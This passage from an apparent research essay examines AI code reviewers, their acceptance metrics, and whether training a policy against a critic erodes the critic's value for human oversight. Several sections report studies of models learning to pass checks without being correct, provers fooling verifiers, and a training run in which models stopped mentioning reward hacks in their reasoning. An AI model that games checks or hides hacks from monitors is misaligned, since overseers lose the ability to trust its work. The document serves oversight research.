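| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | Copilot 72.9%, Cursor 67.2%, Codex 54.8% |
| Anthropic | Nobody marked the finding as incorrect | Over 99% |

Anthropic's measure is the most lenient, because it counts findings that engineers ignore as successes, while Zhong and colleagues' is the strictest, because the final code must resemble the suggestion.

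### Accepted comments and correct comments

None of these measures shows how many comments were correct. Programmers can reject a suggestion even when the criticism behind it is right. Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 AI suggestions that people had replied to but not adopted. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect, but for 24.0% the programmer fixed the problem in a different way, so the critique was probably still useful.

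Cynthia and colleagues found a similar problem with unresolved discussions. They read 470 in which a programmer had replied. In 114, the programmer had accepted the comment but not marked the discussion as resolved. In another 112, the programmer explained that the criticised code was intentional. One reviewer flagged an alert as slow to disappear, and the programmer replied that this was the desired behaviour. The researchers classed only 67 of the 470 comments as incorrect suggestions. These discussions may not be typical, since programmers replied to only about 7% of the unresolved comments.

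Programmers can also be wrong when they reject a comment. Trębacz described several occasions when she thought a comment on her own code was mistaken and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer also found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. This weakens the assumption that checking a reported bug is easier than finding one, at least for bugs that depend on how the parts of a large project interact.

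Acceptance doesn't prove that a comment was correct either. A programmer can mark a discussion resolved without changing anything, or accept a false comment because checking it would take longer than making the edit. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, the strongest predictor of resolution was whether the comment included code the programmer could insert directly. Longer comments were less likely to be resolved. Authority may also explain part of the gap between human and AI reviewers, since a human reviewer can often block a change until its author responds.

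Acceptance rates also leave out the flaws that a reviewer misses. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (September 2025) tested the product on code with known security flaws, including ones that would let an attacker run commands on a database. In that test, Copilot almost never flagged the flaws, though it reliably commented on typos and minor matters of good practice. Yet it had the highest resolution rate in the study by Cynthia and colleagues. Only 18% of its resolved comments concerned code that didn't work properly, compared with about 88% for Cursor and Codex, so its high rate may partly reflect easier requests. Copilot may have improved since the security test, but a high acceptance rate would not show whether it had.

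Some measures even reward a reviewer for making no suggestions. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), a company's account of its own reviewer, defines precision as the share of suggestions that programmers incorporate, and gives a perfect score to any pull request on which the reviewer suggests nothing. If a reviewer suggests nothing on 60 of 100 pull requests, and programmers incorporate half of its suggestions on each of the other 40, its average precision is 80%, even if the first 60 contain serious bugs.

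Researchers could learn more by planting flaws in proposed changes, as the studies of summaries and CriticGPT did, or by counting the bugs that appear after a merge. OpenAI reports fewer cases of merged code later needing a bug fix. This measure is closer to a reviewer's purpose, but OpenAI gives no figures and does not compare the results with those for similar code that its reviewer had not checked.

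### Models that review their own code

AI reviewers increasingly check code that another model, or the same one, has written. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents on GitHub and found AI reviews on 248,641 of them. In about 84% of these cases, the same product had written and reviewed the code. Same-product reviews rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third. Even then, different models may have written and reviewed the code, since some products let users choose among models from several companies. People may also have reviewed some of these changes.

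When Anthropic launched its reviewer, a user quoted by InfoQ (2026) objected that Claude would be both writing and reviewing the code. The danger is that the model will miss the same kind of error in both roles. OpenAI faces the same problem because it uses the same underlying model to write and review code.

Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs of this problem by comparing the reviewer's comments on Codex-written and human-written changes. Authors changed the code after 46% of the comments on Codex's changes and 53% of those on human changes. The researchers concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both. The small gap could come from differences between the changes, or from people paying less attention to code they hadn't written. But the model doesn't comment on errors it can't recognise, so those errors would not affect either percentage.

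They also measured how many known bugs the reviewer found when they limited its computation. It found many of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation the model had used to write the code, which supports the idea that checking code can take less computation than generating it. As they reduced the computation, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. However, the test used only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed, so it was unlikely to include bugs that AI reviewers tend to miss.

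### Human reviewers and the volume of code

AI reviewers respond quickly and cover changes that people would skim. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the company's programmers often waited hours for a first review. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that the median wait for an AI review was 1.2 minutes when a different product had written the code and 4.7 minutes when the same product had. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its AI reviewer.

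AI reviews replace only part of what human reviewers do. Zhong and colleagues found that 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code were questions or other attempts to understand it, while over 95% of AI comments proposed improvements or reported defects. When an AI reviewer started a conversation, it ended after the first comment about 85% of the time. A human reviewer who asks why a change is necessary may learn how the project works, and someone on the project will need that knowledge when the AI reviewer is wrong.

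Some evidence suggests that people now examine code less closely. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied open-source projects by 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with detectable AI involvement, and to 46% for other changes. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI involvement, so comments on those changes fell because reviewers wrote less, not because they reviewed less often.

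The study did not test whether AI reviewers caused the decline. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end of the period. If human reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, comments per line would have fallen to about 35% of their earlier level. People may therefore be reviewing as much as before but not keeping up with the increase in code.

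AI reviewers could ease this shortage of attention or make it worse. Trębacz and colleagues have seen people at OpenAI start to treat a review without objections as a sign that code is safe to deploy. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### More flaws found than fixed

A critique improves a program only if someone confirms the flaw and repairs it. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, gives security researchers and companies access to Anthropic's most capable models so they can find flaws in existing software. Anthropic reports some of these flaws to open-source maintainers and lists them in a public ledger.

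Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck for Infosecurity Magazine. The project had produced 37,966 findings by 2 November, of which the ledger listed 7,349. After subtracting duplicates and withdrawn findings, 5,276 remained:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
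|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

Only about 4% of the reported flaws had a recorded fix. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the project added 11,813 findings between 8 September and 2 November, while the ledger recorded 15 more fixes.

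The ledger probably makes repairs look slower than they are. Maintainers had less than two months to deal with most of the findings it lists, because Anthropic published 4,613 of them after 8 September. VulnCheck counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own software.

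Even so, Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It then moved the work of checking to maintainers by releasing a tool that lets them request a scan and review the results themselves, and by sending nearly 5,000 unverified reports to those who had asked for them.

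Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine still needed assessment. Anthropic claims in its ledger that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are true. One project can't establish the overall error rate, but the contrast shows how much a measured rate can depend on who checks the reports and what they count as a vulnerability.

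### Whether code review is scalable oversight

Bodkin and colleagues write that "there is no documented case" of frontier AI companies using scalable oversight protocols in production. This seems to contradict Trębacz, who described OpenAI's reviewer as scalable oversight and said it checks every internal pull request.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Bodkin and colleagues cite a broad definition (the effective use of limited human oversight) and a narrower one (the supervision of systems that may outperform people at the task). Their statement follows the narrower definition and refers to protocols, such as debate, that researchers have tested in limited settings. AI code review fits the broad definition because a model directs people's limited attention to possible errors. But it is not a debate, and companies use it on a lot of code that a competent programmer could evaluate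 with enough time. The statement also covers only what companies have made public.

The statement is plausible as an account of formal protocols, but it would be wrong as a claim that no frontier company uses model-written critiques to help people oversee models, since OpenAI and Anthropic both do this with code. The products also combine the two uses of critiques. At OpenAI, the person who wrote a change reads the reviewer's comment and often has Codex make the correction. That person can still reject a false critique, as in assisted evaluation, but someone who passes every comment straight to Codex turns the process into a form of self-refinement.

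## Whether training on critiques weakens them as a check for humans

When a developer uses the same critic to improve a policy's answers and to help people judge them, the first use may undermine the second. The worry rests on three premises:

1. A policy that revises or trains until its critic has no complaints keeps mainly the flaws that the critic misses.
2. A critic built from the same model as the policy shares its blind spots, so the flaws it misses are also ones the policy is likely to make.
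3. People read the critic's silence as approval and stop looking for those flaws themselves.

If all three hold, the answers improve while the critiques tell people less and less about the flaws that remain.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, 100 of which are flawed, and its critic catches 60 of the flawed ones. The policy corrects those 60 without damaging anything else, so only 40 flawed answers remain. But if a person now uses the critic to check the answers, it catches almost none of those 40, because it already missed them once.

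An answer that the critic doesn't flag is no less trustworthy after the revision than before. At first, 40 of the 940 unflagged answers were flawed (4.3%), and now 40 of 1,000 are (4.0%). But the critic would have led a person to 60 flawed answers before the revision, and now it leads them to none. The person may also underestimate how many flaws remain. If they know that the critic catches 60% of flawed answers, they can work out from 60 flagged answers that about 100 are flawed. After the revision, the same calculation gives zero, although 40 answers are still flawed.

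How much the critic can still help depends on why it missed the 40 flaws:

| Why the critic misses flaws | Caught at first | Left after revision | Caught on a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't recognise 40 of them | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| It overlooks any flaw 40% of the time, by chance | 60 | 40 | 24 |
| It can't recognise 25 of them and overlooks the rest 20% of the time | 60 | 40 | 12 |

In the last row, 28 flaws remain after another revision, and a third check finds only two or three of them. The critic has not changed, but its recall has fallen from 60% to 30% and then to about 9%.

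The example assumes that the policy can fix every flaw the critic finds. Models often fail to do so, and their revisions sometimes introduce new flaws that the critic can catch. A second check would therefore usually find more in practice than it does in the example, but only because the answers would be worse.

Training could do more damage than revision. Revision removes the flaws that the critic catches and leaves the others alone, whereas training changes what the policy writes. If flawed answers that get past the critic are rewarded as highly as sound ones and are easier to produce, the policy may learn to write more of them, and the 40 could grow. A critic trained alongside the policy might also stop mentioning flaws that it once caught.

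### Learning to get past a check

Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF, and their programming experiment illustrates how a policy can learn to pass a check without improving. People who review programs often write a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Before this training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, although the model had never seen those tests. The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds instead of 540), but the share they misjudged rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

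This experiment used a pair of tests as the check rather than a critic, but the flaws that survived were the kind that simple tests miss, as the first premise predicts. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for correct answers, its mistakes misled people far less often.

The other half of the study, on questions about long stories, is weaker evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the policy had received only the beginning of each story. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the examples did not contain enough of the story to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. Training could therefore teach the policy little except how to sound convincing, because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't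 recognise it.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the experiment with the full stories, a newer model and a prompt that let the model reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking, in which reward rises while accuracy falls. They did not repeat the human evaluations or correct the programming experiment, where the code had also truncated about a third of the prompts. They still expect training on human feedback to create incentives to mislead, but they doubt that the original study shows how strong those incentives are in ordinary RLHF.

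These faults bear on the erosion argument, because a reward model that hasn't read the story resembles a critic that can't see a flaw. Even then, the policy didn't always learn to mislead. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but again removed most of the story, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't decline as it had in the original setup.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested the first premise more directly, with a model as the check. A large model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be right. In one attack, the researchers rewarded the prover for a high score from a fixed verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. They counted the attack as a success if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Verifiers with a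 thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute remained vulnerable through several rounds of retraining.

This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to satisfy a weak, fixed check while its answers get much worse. It is also an extreme case, because the prover was not rewarded for correct answers. The verifier gave only a score, so the experiment doesn't show whether a critic that has to name a flaw would be as easy to satisfy.

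### How far two models share their mistakes

Two models will make some of the same mistakes by chance, so a measure of shared blind spots has to subtract that overlap. A standard one is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share one would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. Take two critics, A and B, that each catch 60 of the 100 flaws in the example. If their misses were unrelated, both would catch 36 flaws and both would miss 16, so they would agree on 52. If they actually agree on 76, then κ = (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5, and B catches only 12 of the 40 flaws that A misses, instead of 24. More generally, if both critics have recall r, B catches a share r(1 − κ) of the flaws that A misses.

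Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that models give to each option. They then had nine models judge other models' exam answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

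Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. The similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. If the trend continues, taking a critic from another company will become a less useful way to avoid shared blind spots as models improve.

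The study measured similarity on multiple-choice questions and did not examine critiques. It also did not establish that similar mistakes cause lenient judgements. That would have required a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

A critic can be useful even if it shares some of the policy's blind spots. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used the same model to write and criticise answers, with a weaker model as the judge. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the programming problems and visual puzzles, but were right 76% to 91% of the time when judging whether an answer was correct. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because a yes-or-no verdict is easier to guess. But in three of five pairings the critic helped the judge reject wrong answers, which it could not have done if it had missed all its own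 mistakes.

But these models had not trained against their own critiques, and similarity may matter more once training rewards a policy for exploiting it. Kirchner and colleagues found that retraining made smaller verifiers more robust, but not a verifier as large as the prover. They suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, but they couldn't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused the result.

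### When a judge adopts the critic's opinion

Earlier evidence on whether people take the absence of criticism as approval was mixed. Trębacz and colleagues saw people at OpenAI starting to do this with code reviews, while the developers studied by Tufano and colleagues were not significantly more confident when they had an automated review.

Elasky and colleagues provide more detailed evidence, though their judges were models. In the baseline, the writer argued for its answer and no one replied. In the debates, a critic read the answer and stated whether it agreed. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often a judge had done its own checking:

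| Writer and critic, judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge did its own checking, no critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

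The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the two pairings without a significant gain, the judge did much less of its own checking with a critic present, and reported the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The critics in those pairings were also no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers, so either problem could explain the lack of a significant gain.

In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rounds made no measurable difference. This supports using a single critique, which uses fewer resources than a full debate.

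But these judges also scored within three points of the critic, even though they nearly always checked its claims. The critics' errors were mostly endorsements of wrong answers, and they rarely invented flaws. A judge can test an alleged flaw by running the program on the input that supposedly breaks it, but an endorsement gives the judge nothing specific to test. If a policy learned to get flaws past one of these critics, many of those flaws would probably get past the judge too. This is an inference, because the study trained no policy. An explicit endorsement may also be more persuasive than silence.

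### A penalty on admitted shortcuts

The clearest recent measurement of a training signal damaging a source of oversight concerns a model's written reasoning. People and monitoring systems read this reasoning to check whether a model is reward hacking, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the pressure against hacking also applied to the reasoning.

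During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training, the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline in mentions.

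The analogy with critiques is closest when one model both answers and criticises, and gets a higher reward if its critique reports no flaws. The model could then increase its reward by leaving flaws out, just as Google's model left hacks out of its reasoning. The analogy is weaker for a separate critic rewarded for better revisions, as in the methods of Xie and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues, because that critic gains by finding flaws the writer can fix. It is also weaker when a model makes an honest mistake, because the model has no admission to leave out. The Google result is therefore a reason for caution about what developers reward, but it is little evidence about critics that learn to be useful.

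### Reasons to expect less erosion

Better models also tend to be better critics, so a new critic may catch flaws that the old one missed. But the models that showed this trend in 2022 had learned by imitation, and Saunders and colleagues did not know whether it would hold if both the answer model and the critique model were trained with reinforcement learning. This matters here because reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, can reward a policy for getting past a critic.

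Developers can also retrain the critic on the flaws that get past it, which is the main idea of the method Kirchner and colleagues proposed. The prover earns rewards for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its sneaky role. Each round starts by training a fresh verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.

Within a round, the sneaky prover typically learned to write wrong solutions that scored as highly as correct ones, but this took more training each round. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack after the first round, at least for the 8,000 training steps the researchers tried. The sneaky solutions could also help train critics, because their flaws became subtler and, in a pilot study, harder for people to spot.

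The helpful prover's solutions, by contrast, became easier to check over the rounds. Contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, judged them more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those the model had written before training, and more of them were correct. A prover trained only on correct final answers solved still more problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible, and contractors became worse at judging them. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover's lower accuracy a legibility tax.

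The second prover was rewarded only for correct answers, and its solutions also became harder to check. A developer therefore can't protect human oversight just by keeping critics out of training. Solutions were easier for people to check when the prover was trained against a regularly retrained verifier.

These results depended on knowing the correct answers, which the researchers used to train both the prover and the verifier. Without known answers, someone has to find the flaws the critic missed before the critic can learn from them. Deliberately planted flaws are one source of training examples, but they may differ from the flaws that a policy learns to get past the critic.

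In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, critiques kept a policy accurate through much more training, which also gives some reason for optimism. But the judge was a model, so the experiment didn't test whether the critiques would still have helped a person.

### Keeping a critic out of training

A developer can reserve one critic for helping people and never use it to reward or revise the policy. Training then doesn't directly reward the policy for getting past that critic. In the worked example, suppose A is the training critic and B the reserved one, and each can catch 60 of the original 100 flaws. After the policy has fixed everything A found, B catches 24 of the remaining 40 if their misses are unrelated, 12 if κ is 0.5, and none if κ is 1. Reserving a copy of the training critic would achieve very little, even if the policy never trained against that copy.

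A reserved critic should differ from the training critic as much as possible, but it doesn't have to be stronger. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion. The larger models improved most on tasks where the two models' mistakes overlapped least. They also learned things from the smaller models' labels that they hadn't learned from correct labels. On some test questions, a smaller model was right and a larger model trained on correct labels was wrong. When the larger model was trained on the smaller model's labels instead, it answered 42.2% of these questions correctly. This suggests that a weaker critic from another family could recognise some flaws that a stronger, more similar one would miss, although the experiment used labels, not critiques.

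If a critic is kept out of training, the policy can't learn from the flaws that only this critic would find. The separation is also hard to maintain. If developers train ten versions of a policy and release the one in which the reserved critic finds the fewest flaws, they are also selecting for flaws that it misses. Choosing among ten versions selects for these flaws far less strongly than thousands of training steps would, but the effect accumulates if the same critic helps to select every new model.

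### How to measure the loss

The separate steps of the argument have more evidence behind them than its conclusion that critiques become less useful to people after a policy has trained on them. Kirchner and colleagues directly measured a policy learning to satisfy a fixed verifier while its accuracy fell, and Goel and colleagues did the same for the overlap between models' mistakes. Google's figures show that training pressure can make a model's reasoning less informative. The conclusion is an inference from such results. None of these experiments compared how much the same critic helped people before and after that training.

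To test whether training weakens the critic as a check, researchers could save the policy's answers at several points in training and find their flaws independently, for example with extensive tests or experts who spend several hours on each answer. People would then judge the answers with and without the critic. If the critic helped them less with later answers, the policy might have learned to evade it, or the remaining flaws might be harder for any critic to find. A critic of similar ability that was kept out of training would help separate these explanations, because harder flaws should make it less useful too.

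If the critic had also been trained, the researchers would need to test its latest version on the earliest answers. If that version missed flaws the critic had caught at the start, the critic itself would have become worse, and retraining the policy would not fix it.
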